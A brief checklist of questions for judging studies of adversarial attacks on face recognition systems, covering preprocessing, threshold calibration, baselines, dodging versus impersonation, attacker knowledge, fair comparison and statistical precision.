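- **Front end:** Did the altered picture go through detection, alignment and resizing as it would in the deployed system?
- **Threshold:** Did the researchers calibrate it with that front end on labelled pairs of different people, and do they give its value and false match rate?
- **Baseline:** How often did clean pictures and random noise of equal size produce the same outcome?
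- **Goal:** Are there separate figures for dodging and impersonation, given that, as Zhou and colleagues found, success at one does not guarantee the other?
- **Missed faces:** How many of the successes came from the detector?
- **Knowledge:** Was the tested network among the surrogates, and did the attacker know about any defence?
- **Comparison:** Did competing attacks have the same budget, front end and photographs?
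- **Precision:** How many people took part, and is the difference larger than the margin of error?
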